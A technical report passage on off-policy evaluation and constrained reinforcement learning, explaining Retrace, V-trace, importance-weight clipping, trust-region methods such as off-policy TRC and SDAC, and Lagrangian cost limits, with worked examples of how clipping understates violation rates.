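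The coefficients k determine how much a later temporal difference affects the estimate for the first action. The methods differ only in this choice, with λ a setting between 0 and 1:

| Method | Coefficient k_t | Variance | Guaranteed to converge | Uses full episodes if π ≈ μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | w_t | High | For any π and μ | Yes |
| Q^π(λ) | λ | Low | Only if π is close to μ | Yes |
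| Tree backup | λ·π(a_t\|s_t) | Low | For any π and μ | No |
| Retrace | λ·min(1, w_t) | Low | For any π and μ | Yes |

Retrace caps each ratio at 1, so the product can't exceed 1. Munos and colleagues prove that if every coefficient lies between 0 and w_t, each update multiplies the largest error in Q by at most γ, whatever the two policies are. The critic therefore converges to Q^π, the true value of the target policy. Clipping doesn't change this limit because the bracket already averages the next action over π. Once the critic equals Q^π, every bracket averages zero, and it still does when multiplied by a clipped coefficient.

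The theorem assumes exact averages and a table with a separate entry for each state and action. Clipping also reduces the weight of later temporal differences. In the 50/50 example with λ = 1, the capped ratios average 0.9, so a temporal difference 20 steps later keeps about 12% of its weight (own arithmetic). If a cost appears only at the end of a long episode, the critic therefore needs many updates to propagate it back to earlier steps. Off-policy TRC, a constrained trust-region algorithm, also uses Retrace.

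### V-trace and its two caps

Retrace needs a critic for every action. V-trace, which Conformal CPO uses, needs only the value of each state. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, designed it for a system in which many machines run episodes and send them to a central learner. By the time an episode arrives, the learner may have updated its policy several times. The V-trace target for the value of the first state is

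v₀ = V(s₀) + Σ γ^t · (k₀…k_{t−1}) · min(ρ̄, w_t) · ( c_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t) ), with k_t = min(c̄, w_t).

There are two caps, ρ̄ and c̄, and c̄ has nothing to do with cost. The cap ρ̄ applies to the ratio that multiplies each temporal difference. V-trace has no average over the actions of π, so this ratio has to turn the logged actions into a sample from π. Capping it changes the mixture of actions, and with it the policy that the critic evaluates:

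π_ρ̄(a|s) = min( ρ̄μ(a|s), π(a|s) ) / Σ_b min( ρ̄μ(b|s), π(b|s) ).

The cap c̄ plays the same role as the cap in Retrace. It limits the product that weights later temporal differences in the updates to earlier states, so it affects how fast the critic converges but not the value function it converges to.

The contraction theorem requires ρ̄ ≥ c̄ and a number β in (0, 1] such that the average of min(ρ̄, w₀) under μ is at least β. Under these conditions, the exact V-trace update has a single fixed point, V^{π_ρ̄}, the value function of the policy above. Each update multiplies the largest error by at most 1 − (1 − γ)β, which is below 1. For updates from sampled episodes, Espeholt and colleagues prove convergence to the same point if there are finitely many states and actions, every state appears infinitely often in the log, and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

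The average in the condition equals the denominator of π_ρ̄. With ρ̄ = 1, it is one minus the total variation between the two policies, so β measures how much they overlap. The overlap between the controller's μ and π is 0.7, so with γ = 0.99 the error shrinks by at least 0.7% per update. The controller uses γ = 1, where the bound does not guarantee contraction. But it has at most four rounds, so the values are determined one by one, working back from the last round, and the fixed point is the same.

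The next table shows the same decision with different values of ρ̄. The last column is the plain average of each outcome multiplied by its capped ratio, which is the simplest form of *truncated importance sampling* (own arithmetic).

| Cap ρ̄ | Policy that V-trace evaluates | Its error rate | Plain truncated average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), which is μ | 15.5% | 7.8% |
| 1 | (0.43, 0.43, 0.14) | 13.6% | 9.5% |
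| 2 | (0.375, 0.375, 0.25) | 12.5% | 10.0% |
| 4 | (0.30, 0.30, 0.40), which is π | 11.0% | 11.0% |

The two methods err in opposite directions here. V-trace evaluates a policy between μ and π, and μ makes more errors, so V-trace overstates the error rate. Truncation only removes weight, so the truncated average can only be too low. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) describes how earlier work used this property to build a cautious lower bound on reward. For a cost, however, an estimate that is too low is dangerous. The cap is also difficult to choose, and *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020) reports that this problem lacks good practical solutions.

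The policy that V-trace evaluates can be far from both the behaviour policy and the target policy. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Shared Experience Replay* (Schmitt, Hessel and Simonyan, 2019) gives an example in which the behaviour policy almost always turns left and the target policy almost always turns right. With ρ̄ = 1, V-trace evaluates a policy that turns left or right with equal probability, however much data it has.

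Clipping also distorts the policy update. Schmitt and colleagues show that V-trace's policy gradient in effect multiplies the value of each action by min(1, ρ̄μ/π), which understates the value of actions that π takes much more often than μ does. As a result, the policy may not reach even a local optimum. To counter this, they mix in fresh data. In a set of simulated 3D tasks, learning was stable when one transition in eight was fresh, and performance fell significantly when every transition was old. They also discard data from states where KL(π‖π_ρ̄) is too large. Without this filter, agents that shared their data did worse than agents that used no old data.

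### A violation that clipping hides

A robot can take a shortcut that violates the constraint half the time, or a longer route that never does. The old policy μ took the shortcut in 2% of episodes and the new policy π takes it in 10%, so their true violation rates are 1% and 5%. If the violation rate must not exceed 2%, π is unacceptable.

The importance ratio for the shortcut is 5. With a cap of 1, the truncated average gives an estimate of 1.0% for π's violation rate. V-trace evaluates a policy that takes the shortcut in 2.2% of episodes, so its estimate is 1.1%. Both estimates make π look safe, and more data from μ would reduce their variance but not their bias. The table compares four ways of estimating π's violation rate from 1,000 episodes (own arithmetic).

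| Data | Weight of a violation | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh episodes from π | 1 | 5.0% | 0.7 points |
| Old log, unclipped | 5 | 5.0% | 1.6 points |
| Old log, clipped at 1 | 1 | 1.0% | 0.3 points |
| A policy that takes the shortcut half of the time | 0.2 | 5.0% | 0.3 points |

The clipped estimate could easily look reliable because its standard error is small. The policy update also underweights the shortcut's cost, counting it at a fifth of its true size by Schmitt and colleagues' formula.

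The error grows when a violation takes several steps. Suppose a violation requires three risky choices in a row, and μ makes each with probability 0.1 while π makes each with probability 0.2. The true violation rate of π is 0.8%. V-trace with a cap of 1 evaluates a policy that makes each risky choice with probability about 0.11, which gives a violation rate of 0.14% (own arithmetic).

Removing the cap makes the estimate correct on average again but brings back the variance, and few methods reduce that variance for a probability constraint. Per-step weighting helps when costs arrive early, but a violation of a limit on total cost is often known only near the end of the episode, when the product includes nearly every ratio. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) estimates the whole distribution of an episode's return by multiplying an indicator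 by the full weight W. It shows that the largest error across thresholds is of order √(E[W²]/n) for n episodes, and that no estimator can improve on this rate for every problem.

For episodes of 100 steps in the 50/50 example, E[W²] is about 50. Suppose violations occur in 2% of episodes and are independent of the weights. Then 10,000 logged episodes estimate the violation rate with a standard error of 1 percentage point, compared with 0.14 points for 10,000 fresh episodes (own arithmetic). The error is larger if episodes with violations have above-average weights, as they do with the shortcut.

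CVaR is no easier to estimate this way. Huang and colleagues bound the error in the CVaR estimate by D/ε times the error in the estimated distribution, where D is the largest possible cost. At ε = 0.02, an error of one percentage point in the distribution could shift the CVaR estimate by up to half of D (own arithmetic).

A critic can help if it predicts the distribution of future costs instead of only their average. Huang and colleagues build a doubly robust estimator on this idea. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression*, estimate the full distribution with a neural network and report that this takes no more data than conventional methods need for a single average. But a better estimator doesn't add violations to the log, which contains about ten per 1,000 episodes in the shortcut example.

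The last row of the table shows a case where importance sampling helps. If the behaviour policy is designed to cause violations, they are common in the data and have small weights. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) learns such a sampling policy. Causing violations deliberately is reasonable in a simulator, but not with a real robot. Old logs tend to contain few violations, because they come from policies that were already learning to avoid them.

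The same difficulty arises when deciding where to collect more data. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) uses a short pilot run to find the states and actions that most affect the tail, then samples those more heavily. If the pilot misses a rare, severe outcome, the method samples too little from the states and actions where the worst episodes begin. The paper applies this concern to systems built from language models, where each run takes several model calls and the budget limits how well rare failures can be measured.

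### Different actions and different states

Data logged under μ differs from the data π would generate in two ways. The policy π takes different actions from μ in a given state, and it reaches different states because its earlier actions differ. The ratio w_t corrects only for the action at step t. Correcting for the probability of being in the state at step t requires the product of all the earlier ratios.

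Of 1,000 questions in the controller's log, about 100 went to a second round, but π would send 400 there. An algorithm that weights each second-round decision only by its own ratio still counts the second round as if one question in ten reached it (own arithmetic). CPO's surrogate has the same error when π moves away from the current policy.

With a table of values, V-trace and Retrace can tolerate a difference between how often the target policy π and the behaviour policy μ visit each state. The critic learns each state's value separately, so it doesn't matter how often a state appears in the log, as long as it keeps appearing. A neural network shares its parameters between states, and it fits the states that are common in the log best. The policy update also averages over the states in the log, so it gives too little weight to states that π would visit often but μ rarely visited.

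Liu and colleagues correct the states directly. Let ρ_μ(s) and ρ_π(s) be the shares of time that the two policies spend in state s. Then the average cost per step under π is

E[ ( ρ_π(s)/ρ_μ(s) ) · ( π(a|s)/μ(a|s) ) · c ], with s and a from the log.

This estimator uses one ratio for the state and one for the action, so its variance no longer grows with the length of the episode. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with states arranged in a circle. One policy moves clockwise with some probability, and the other moves counterclockwise with the same probability. The variance of the product of ratios grows exponentially with episode length. But by symmetry both policies spend equal time in every state, so the state ratio is 1 everywhere and a single action ratio is enough.

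The state ratio is usually unknown. Liu and colleagues estimate it from the condition that, in the long run, the weighted flow into each state must equal that state's weight. They train one function to represent the ratio and another to find where this condition fails. This reduces variance but adds bias from errors in the learned ratio. The formula also covers only costs that add up over steps. To apply it to a limit on the total cost, the state would have to include the running total, as in Canary, and the learned ratio would have to be accurate in the rarely visited states just below the limit.

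### Drift between sampling and training in language models

In reinforcement learning of language models, off-policy correction is a practical concern even for algorithms meant to be on-policy. Each action is a *token* (a word or part of a word), so an answer of 4,096 tokens is an episode of 4,096 steps. One program generates the answers and another computes the updates, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when they use the same parameters. *Beyond Precision* (2026) traces this difference to rounding, which makes the result depend on the order of the calculations.

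*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds two more causes. Training may run several updates ahead of the program that generates the answers. In *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, a rounding difference can send a token to a different sub-network and abruptly change a probability.

The abrupt changes are the more serious problem for importance weights. If the KL divergence between the two programs were 0.0001 at every token, the second moment of the product of the ratios over 4,096 tokens would be only about 2.3. But a single token with a probability of 0.001 during sampling and 0.9 during training has a ratio of 900 (own arithmetic). PPO's clipping does not limit a large ratio when the advantage is negative, so such a token in a bad answer can cause a very large update.

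The trust-region bounds are less usable than the weights. Li and colleagues show that the classical bound on the surrogate's error grows with the square of the answer's length. At 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 per token, the bound is 1,677, although the reward can't exceed 1. Their own bounds reduce this to between 4.1 and 8.2 under further assumptions about the divergence over the whole answer, which is still too weak to guarantee anything in this example. To bring the best of the KL-based bounds down from 8.2 to 1, the largest KL divergence at any token would have to be about 35 times smaller, with the divergence over the whole answer unchanged (own arithmetic).

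All of these bounds depend on the token where the two policies differ most, so Li and colleagues discard an entire answer if the KL divergence at any token exceeds a threshold. Dropping only that token would stabilise the update but not restore the guarantee, because the two policies would still differ there. However, the check covers only the contexts in the batch, while the bounds use the maximum over all possible contexts.

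Experiments suggest that truncating importance weights isn't enough to keep training stable. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), runs with either plain or truncated importance weights drifted further from the sampling policy and then collapsed, even at very low learning rates. Runs with a trust region stayed stable and reached almost perfect rewards. The region had to be centred on the policy that generated the answers, because when it was centred on the training program's recomputed probabilities, the mismatch grew and performance collapsed.

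*Beyond Precision* also found that truncating the weights, or dropping tokens or answers with extreme weights, sometimes only delayed the collapse. It proposes a learning-rate schedule as a remedy. This is hard to reconcile with the collapses at very low learning rates, though the two papers' setups may differ enough to explain the discrepancy.

A single cap on the ratio for all tokens may also be unsuitable. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the mismatch behaves like a shift in a token's log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and that the size of this shift depends much less on the model's confidence than the ratio does. Its method therefore caps the shift instead of the ratio. If the cap lets the odds grow at most fourfold, the ratio can reach 3.1 for a token with a sampling probability of 0.1, but only 1.08 for one with a probability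 of 0.9 (own arithmetic). On three mixture-of-experts models, the method had the highest average over five benchmarks among those tested. The cap bounds the second moment, and the weight it cuts off determines the bias. For a cost limit, this bias would matter most if the violations were among the answers that lost weight.

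## Using old data in a constrained trust-region update

The simplest way to reduce CPO's need for fresh episodes is to mix old ones into each new batch. Without other changes, this introduces several errors. CPO divides by the current policy π's probability of each logged action, even when an older policy μ chose that action. It also estimates the current cost J_C(π) from the whole batch, which includes episodes from older policies. Dividing by μ's recorded probability corrects the first error, and measuring J_C(π) only on the newest episodes corrects the second. But the old episodes still contain the states μ visited rather than those π would visit, and this is harder to correct.

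Suppose the question-answering controller has an error rate of 10%, which is its limit. The policy that produced the log sent 10% of questions to a second round, while the current policy sends 40%. A proposed update makes better choices in the first round, which lowers the error rate by 1 percentage point, but it adds 5 points to the error rate among questions that reach the second round. The surrogate uses the log's mixture of states, so it predicts a change of −1 + 0.1 × 5 = −0.5 points and an error rate of 9.5%. With the current policy's mixture, the change is −1 + 0.4 × 5 = +1 point, so the true rate is 11% (own arithmetic).

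The KL divergence has the same problem, because CPO averages both the divergence and its approximating matrix H over the same states. Suppose the update has a KL divergence of 0.005 at the first-round decision and 0.05 at the second. The average over all decisions is then 0.009 in the log, which is within a limit of δ = 0.01, but 0.018 under the current policy (own arithmetic).

CPO's line search recomputes the surrogate cost and the KL divergence from the same log, so it can't detect either error. A shorter step doesn't help. If every effect of the update shrinks to a tenth, the surrogate predicts that the error rate will fall by 0.05 points, while the true rate rises by 0.1 points.

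### Three policies instead of two

Iwaki and Asada showed in *On- and Off-Policy Monotonic Policy Improvement* (2017) that a trust-region method can guarantee steady improvement from a mixture of fresh and old samples, and they tested a simple version on two classical benchmarks. Meng, Zheng and colleagues developed the version that constrained methods later adopted in *An Off-Policy Trust Region Policy Optimization Method With Monotonic Improvement Guarantee* (2021). Their algorithm, off-policy TRPO, has no cost limit, but its formulas apply equally well to cost and are written for cost here.

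Off-policy TRPO distinguishes the behaviour policy μ, the current policy π and the new policy π′. Its surrogate is

surrogate cost = J_C(π) + 1/(1 − γ) · E[ (π′(a|s)/μ(a|s)) · A_C^π(s,a) ], with s from ρ_μ and a from μ.

The states and actions come from μ, but the advantages are those of π, so the algorithm has to use its current critic to re-estimate the advantages for old data. If π′ = π, the expected advantage is zero in every state, and the surrogate equals J_C(π) however old the data are.

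For other policies, the size of the error follows from the argument behind CPO's bound. Let TV(μ,π′) be the largest total variation between μ and π′ in any state, and let A_max be the largest cost advantage of any action, ignoring its sign. As before, the probability that μ and π′ have chosen different actions before step t is at most t · TV(μ,π′). The expected advantage of π′ in any state is at most 2 · TV(π,π′) · A_max, because it would be zero if π′ were equal to π. The error at step t is therefore at most 4t · TV(μ,π′) · TV(π,π′) · A_max. Adding up the discounted steps gives the *product-of-distances bound*:

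error ≤ 4γ/(1 − γ)² · A_max · TV(μ,π′) · TV(π,π′)

With fresh data, μ = π and both distances equal the size of the step, so halving the step divides the bound by four. With old data, TV(μ,π′) stays close to TV(μ,π) however small the step is. Halving the step then halves both the bound and the expected improvement, which is why a shorter step could not fix the controller's update.

The same reasoning limits the usefulness of the steady-improvement guarantee. Meng and colleagues prove that maximising the surrogate reward minus a penalty based on this bound never lowers the true reward. The improvement in the surrogate is at most 2 · TV(π,π′) · A_max/(1 − γ), where A_max now refers to reward. The penalty exceeds this maximum whenever TV(μ,π) is greater than (1 − γ)/(2γ), which is 0.25% at the γ = 0.995 used in their experiments (own arithmetic). When μ differs from π by more than that, the best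 guaranteed update is to leave the policy unchanged.

Like TRPO and CPO, the practical algorithm therefore replaces the penalty with a trust region. It collects 5,000 steps, updates the policy once with them, and then makes four more updates with samples from a buffer of the last 50,000 steps. On nine simulated control tasks, it reached the same returns as TRPO with fewer steps in the environment. On the six harder tasks, it also had a higher peak return than four other trust-region methods that reuse data. In a test of nine values of δ on two tasks, 0.01 worked best. With smaller values, the algorithm made too little use of the old data, and larger values made training unstable.

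Meng and colleagues checked for steady improvement in a four-square grid with episodes of at most three steps, which is small enough to calculate a policy's exact return. Off-policy TRPO improved at every update, while the other four methods sometimes got worse. This is weak evidence for a claim about robots with many joints. *An Improved Trust-Region Method for Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports in its abstract that off-policy trust-region methods have had limited success in high-dimensional control compared with other off-policy algorithms. This is compatible with Meng and colleagues' results, because they compared their method only with other trust-region methods.

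### A trust region that shrinks as the data age

To control the error, the trust region has to limit the product of the two distances. The distance from μ to π′ is at most the distance from μ to π plus the distance from π to π′. Let K_old be KL(μ‖π), which measures how stale the data are, and let K_new be KL(π‖π′), the size of the next step. By Pinsker's inequality, the product of distances is then at most half of the left-hand side of

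K_new + √(K_old · K_new) ≤ δ.

Off-policy TRPO uses the constraint in this form. But the square root has a kink at K_new = 0, so it has no finite curvature for the usual quadratic approximation. Kim and Oh (2023), in *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk*, remove the kink by solving for K_new:

K_new ≤ δ + K_old/2 − √( K_old · (δ + K_old/4) )

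The right-hand side doesn't depend on the new policy, so the algorithm can calculate it before the update and then use an ordinary KL limit. The next table shows values calculated for this report from the formula with δ = 0.001, as in Kim and Oh's experiments. The step length is proportional to the square root of the KL divergence.

| Staleness, KL(μ‖π) | Permitted step, KL(π‖π′) | Step length compared with fresh data |
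|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.00038 | 62% |
| 0.01 | 0.00008 | 29% |
| 0.1 | 0.00001 | 10% |

For very stale data, the permitted divergence is about δ²/K_old, so it falls to about a tenth when the data are ten times as stale.

Staleness in turn depends on the size of earlier steps. Kim and Oh's buffer usually covers the last 50 updates. If successive updates point in unrelated directions, the KL divergence from an old policy grows roughly in proportion to the number of updates since. The formula then converges to a KL divergence of about 0.17δ per update, or 41% of the step length for fresh data. If all the updates point in the same direction, the divergence grows with the square of their number, and the formula converges to about 0.03δ, or 18% of the step length (own arithmetic). In return, each update uses 5,000 steps of data instead of only the 1,000 new ones. Reuse therefore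 helps most when noisy estimates are the main obstacle to learning, and least when the policy still has to move far in a clear direction.

The adaptive trust region keeps the worst-case bound the same as it would be with fresh data, but that bound is already high, as it is for CPO. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, the surrogate cost can be wrong by about 20 · A_max (my calculation).

Even this bound requires the KL limits to hold in every state. Both algorithms instead limit the average over the states in the log, because they can't compute the maximum when states are continuous. The average can stay within the limit even if the policy changes a lot in rare states, which may be the dangerous ones. With fresh data and δ = 0.001, a state that makes up 1% of the log could have a KL divergence of 0.1, a hundred times the limit, if the policy stayed the same everywhere else (own arithmetic).

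### A CVaR limit from old data

Kim and Oh use this trust region in *off-policy TRC*, an off-policy version of their earlier algorithm TRC, which stands for trust region CVaR. It limits the CVaR of an episode's total cost, on the assumption that this cost has a Gaussian distribution. CVaR then depends only on the mean m and the standard deviation σ:

CVaR_ε = m + k_ε·σ, where k_ε = φ(Φ⁻¹(ε))/ε.

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of its cumulative distribution function. The main experiments use the worst eighth of episodes, ε = 0.125, for which k_ε is about 1.65. If the cost is Gaussian, it is more than 1.65 standard deviations above its mean 5% of the time, so this CVaR limit is the same as a 5% limit on the probability of exceeding d. Without the Gaussian assumption, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that at most 27% of episodes exceed d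 (own arithmetic). The difference matters in practice because the Gaussian tail assumption failed badly in two of Canary's test environments.

The standard deviation requires an estimate of the average squared cost. Off-policy TRC has a second surrogate for it, with the same structure as the one for the mean:

surrogate squared cost = E[C²] + 1/(1 − γ²) · E[ (π′(a|s)/μ(a|s)) · A₂^π(s,a) ].

A₂ is the advantage for the squared cost, and the states come from μ with a discount of γ² per step. Kim and Oh combine the two surrogates in the CVaR formula and bound the error of the resulting estimate, again by a multiple of TV(μ,π′) · TV(π,π′). If no policy in the trust region meets the CVaR limit, the algorithm drops the reward objective and minimises the estimated CVaR.

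The surrogate for the squared cost would have an error even with fresh data. From a state with immediate cost c, the squared total is c² + 2γc × (later cost) + γ² × (later cost)². The middle term depends on the later cost under the new policy, but the surrogate uses the later cost under the current policy. Suppose every episode starts with a cost of 1 and then adds another 1 with probability p. Ignoring discounting, the average squared cost is 1 + 3p. If an update raises p from 0.1 to 0.2, the true value rises from 1.3 to 1.6, but the surrogate rises only to 1.4. The surrogate for the mean is correct at 1.2, so the estimated variance is negative, at 1.4 − 1.2² = −0.04 (own arithmetic).

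This error shrinks only in proportion to the step. Kim and Oh's bound for fresh data has no term for this error and shrinks with the square of the step, so for small enough steps the true CVaR in this example is above their bound. Canary avoids the problem because its state includes the cost so far.

Off-policy TRC estimates J_C(π) and E[C²] for the current policy from the newest steps (1,000 in most experiments) and uses the buffer only to predict how an update would change these values. Old data can therefore make the update direction less noisy, but they can't improve the estimate of how far the current policy is from its limit. For a rare event, the current values are harder to estimate than the change.

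The two surrogates use unclipped importance ratios. Only the critics, which learn with Retrace, clip them.

### Experiments with off-policy TRC

Kim and Oh tested the algorithm on two locomotion tasks, on three navigation tasks from Safety Gym (the predecessor of Safety Gymnasium) and on a wheeled robot called Jackal. In the locomotion tasks, the cost rises when a simulated cheetah tilts its body too far or a two-legged walker sinks too low. In the navigation tasks, it rises as the robot approaches an obstacle. Each simulated result comes from five training runs. A violation is a step with a cost of at least 0.5. The score is the reward divided by one plus the number of violations, so a reward of 30 with two violations scores the same as a reward of 10 with none.

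Off-policy TRC and a version with ε = 1, which like CPO limits only the average cost, had the highest scores and the fewest total violations on every task. The CVaR limit led to fewer violations than the average-cost limit on the cheetah task and two of the navigation tasks, but it lowered the score on the cheetah task. It made little difference to violations for the walker and a four-legged robot. The cheetah task was a weak test of safety, since even off-policy TRPO, which ignores cost, had close to zero violations.

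Kim and Oh trained the Jackal policies in simulation, then ran them on the real robot without further training. Coming within 0.2 metres of an obstacle counted as a failure and ended the episode. Neither off-policy nor on-policy TRC had any violations or failures in ten episodes, while CPO had a failure. Ten episodes without a failure are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 26% (own arithmetic). The test shows that the off-policy TRC policy transfers to a real robot, but not that old data made it safer.

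In a separate test, Kim and Oh fed old data to on-policy TRC as if it were fresh, which caused more violations than using off-policy TRC. They attribute the difference to their surrogates. However, treating old data as fresh also switches off the adaptive trust region, because it sets the assumed staleness to zero. The test confirms that reusing old data without correction is harmful, but it doesn't separate the effect of the surrogates from that of the adaptive trust region.

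They also varied the amount of data on one navigation task. The default is a batch of 5,000 steps from a buffer of 50,000, with 1,000 new steps before each update.

| Change from the default | Reward | Final violations per 1,000 steps | Total violations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | 0.7 | 45,238 |
| Batch of 2,000 | 17.1 | 2.4 | 85,211 |
| Batch of 10,000 | 14.6 | 0.7 | 27,951 |
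| 500 new steps per update | 15.3 | 1.6 | 42,945 |
| 2,000 new steps per update | 13.9 | 0.6 | 39,407 |
| Buffer of 20,000 | 14.9 | 1.7 | 52,788 |
| Buffer of 100,000 | 15.1 | 0.8 | 45,731 |

Raising the batch size from 2,000 to 10,000 had by far the largest effect, reducing total violations by two-thirds. Kim and Oh say that more new steps per update also mean fewer violations, but the total rose from 42,945 to 45,238 before falling to 39,407, so the table supports this only for the final policies. Doubling the buffer from 50,000 to 100,000 changed little, although the data were older and the trust region should have allowed only smaller steps. In every setting, the standard deviation of the final violation rate was larger than the average, so small differences may be noise.

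### Several limits and a distributional critic

In *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, Kim, Lee and Oh (2023) extend this work to robots that must satisfy several constraints at once. Their algorithm, SDAC, takes its surrogates for old data from off-policy TRC, so the gap in the squared cost presumably remains. However, it returns to a fixed KL limit, so the permitted step doesn't shrink as the data age.

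SDAC differs from off-policy TRC mainly in its critics. Each critic predicts a set of quantiles of the future cost, from which the algorithm calculates the mean and the squared cost. To train the critics, SDAC combines predictions that look one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on, and corrects each for the change of policy with the full product of importance ratios. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets the weight of the longer predictions. On one navigation task, a higher λ reduced violations, which suggests less bias in the cost estimates, but it also lowered the score because the estimates were noisier.

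With several limits, sometimes no policy in the trust region meets them all. A simple recovery rule reduces one violated cost at a time, which may increase another. SDAC instead uses a linear approximation to compute the smallest step that lowers every violated cost and keeps the others within their limits. It then shortens this step to fit the trust region. Kim and colleagues prove that the policy meets all the limits after finitely many of these updates if the trust region is small enough and the constraints are convex functions of the policy's parameters. For neural-network policies, the constraints are generally not convex.

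In four Safety Gym tasks with a limit based on the worst quarter of episodes, SDAC had on average 1.78 times fewer violations than the next-best method. It was safer than off-policy TRC in most cases. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the distributional critics, although the two algorithms also have different trust regions. In walking tasks with three limits each, SDAC met all of them in about half as many steps as the next-best method.

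SDAC no longer assumes a Gaussian distribution when it estimates the mean and standard deviation, but the constraint is still m + k_ε·σ ≤ d. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that m + k_ε·σ is not a coherent risk measure, which means that it can rate one policy as riskier than another even though its cost is never higher. Suppose one policy always has a cost of 10, and another has a cost of 10 in 90% of episodes and 0 in the rest. With k_ε = 1.27, the value for the worst quarter, the first policy scores 10 and the second scores 9 + 1.27 × 3 = 12.8 (own arithmetic). With d = 12, the constraint would accept the first policy and reject the second.

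### Sample reuse in PPO

Results about old data are more precise for PPO without cost limits. In *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization with Sample Reuse*, Queeney, Paschalidis and Cassandras (2021) prove an improvement bound for data from the last several policies. Its penalty is also a product of two factors: the largest expected advantage of the new policy in any state, and the total variation between the new policy and the old ones. The total variation only has to be averaged over the states in the log. Off-policy TRC's replacement of a maximum with an average is therefore justified for the distance to the behaviour policy, but not for the other factor, which depends on the current step.

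Their algorithm, GePPO, also changes PPO's clipping. PPO's objective stops increasing once the ratio of an action's new probability to its probability under the policy that collected the data leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2 in the direction the advantage favours. If an action had probability 0.1 under an old policy and has probability 0.2 under the current one, the ratio is 2 before the update begins. If its advantage is positive, the action contributes no gradient in PPO. GePPO centres the range on the current ratio, so it allows 1.8 to 2.2, or a new probability between 0.18 and 0.22 (own arithmetic). It also lowers the learning rate when the estimated total variation between the current and new policies is too large.

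Montenegro, Venturelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization*, study a simpler scheme that keeps each sample's original advantage estimate instead of recomputing it. Their bound then contains a penalty that the choice of new policy can't reduce, and they conclude that the policies in the window should be close together. Under a cost limit this would be a serious drawback, because the surrogate could be wrong even if the policy doesn't change. Off-policy TRPO and off-policy TRC avoid this error by recomputing advantages, to the extent that their critics are accurate.

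One of their two variants uses the *balance heuristic*, which divides the new policy's probability of an action by the action's average probability under all the policies in the window. Suppose four past policies chose an action with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the new policy chooses it with probability 0.4. The ordinary ratio is 4 for samples from the first policy, but the balance heuristic gives 0.4/0.25 = 1.6 for samples from any of them (own arithmetic). The heuristic reduces variance without adding the bias of clipping, so it would also suit the cost surrogates.

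Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) point out in *SGPC* that most off-policy algorithms with cost limits use Lagrange multipliers instead of a trust region. Their algorithm does too, but like off-policy TRC, it relies on fresh episodes to find the current cost. It compares the cost critic's average prediction on replayed states with the average cost of the latest episodes, and subtracts the difference from the critic's predictions. They call this correction a heuristic because the two averages cover different states and different numbers of remaining steps.

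## Off-policy alternatives and the underestimation of cost

Most off-policy algorithms with a cost limit use neither importance ratios nor CPO's constrained step. Many of them build on *soft actor-critic* (SAC), which stores every transition in a replay buffer and trains its critics and its policy on random samples from it. A stored transition shows what followed action a in state s, and that does not depend on which policy chose the action. The cost critic therefore learns from

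target for Q_C(s,a) = c + γQ_C(s′,a′), with a′ from the current policy π.

The policy update then raises the probability of actions with good critic estimates, with a bonus for randomness so that the policy keeps exploring. The algorithm has no ratios to clip, but it depends entirely on its critics' estimates, even for actions that rarely occur in the buffer.

### One multiplier update, and many

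SAC-Lagrangian adds a cost limit d to this scheme. Its policy maximises Q_R − λQ_C, and the Lagrange multiplier λ is updated by the primal-dual rule from CPO's experiments, which adds α times the estimated excess over d. The estimate comes from the critic's predictions on replayed states instead of from fresh episodes. For example, with d = 25, α = 0.05, λ = 1 and a true cost of 30, an accurate estimate raises λ to 1.25. If the critic's estimate is 22, λ falls to 0.85, and the next policy update gives cost less weight even though the current policy already exceeds the limit (own arithmetic).

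Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that estimation errors do less harm in a reward critic than in a cost critic. A reward critic can be far off and still improve the policy as long as it ranks the actions correctly, but the cost estimate has to be right in absolute terms because the algorithm compares it with the cost limit d.

Errors of this kind add up over repeated updates. Suppose the policy adapts fully to each new multiplier λ and then has a true cost of 40 − 10λ, so that the right multiplier is 1.5. The table starts from λ = 0 and shows the true cost when the estimate is accurate, two updates old, or always 5 too low (own arithmetic).

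| Updates | Accurate estimate | Two updates old | 5 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 28.8 | 25.0 | 32.5 |
| 4 | 25.9 | 13.8 | 30.6 |
| 6 | 25.2 | 17.5 | 30.2 |
| 8 | 25.1 | 28.8 | 30.0 |
| 10 | 25.0 | 33.4 | 30.0 |

With the old estimate, λ keeps rising after the policy has reached the limit. It peaks at 2.6, which makes the policy far too cautious, and then falls so far that the cost exceeds the limit again. With the biased estimate, nothing oscillates, but the cost settles at 30 and further training doesn't lower it.

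In practice, the policy doesn't adapt fully to each multiplier. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) notes that training the policy to convergence before every multiplier step could be computationally prohibitive, and suggests updating the policy and multiplier in parallel, which adds a further delay.

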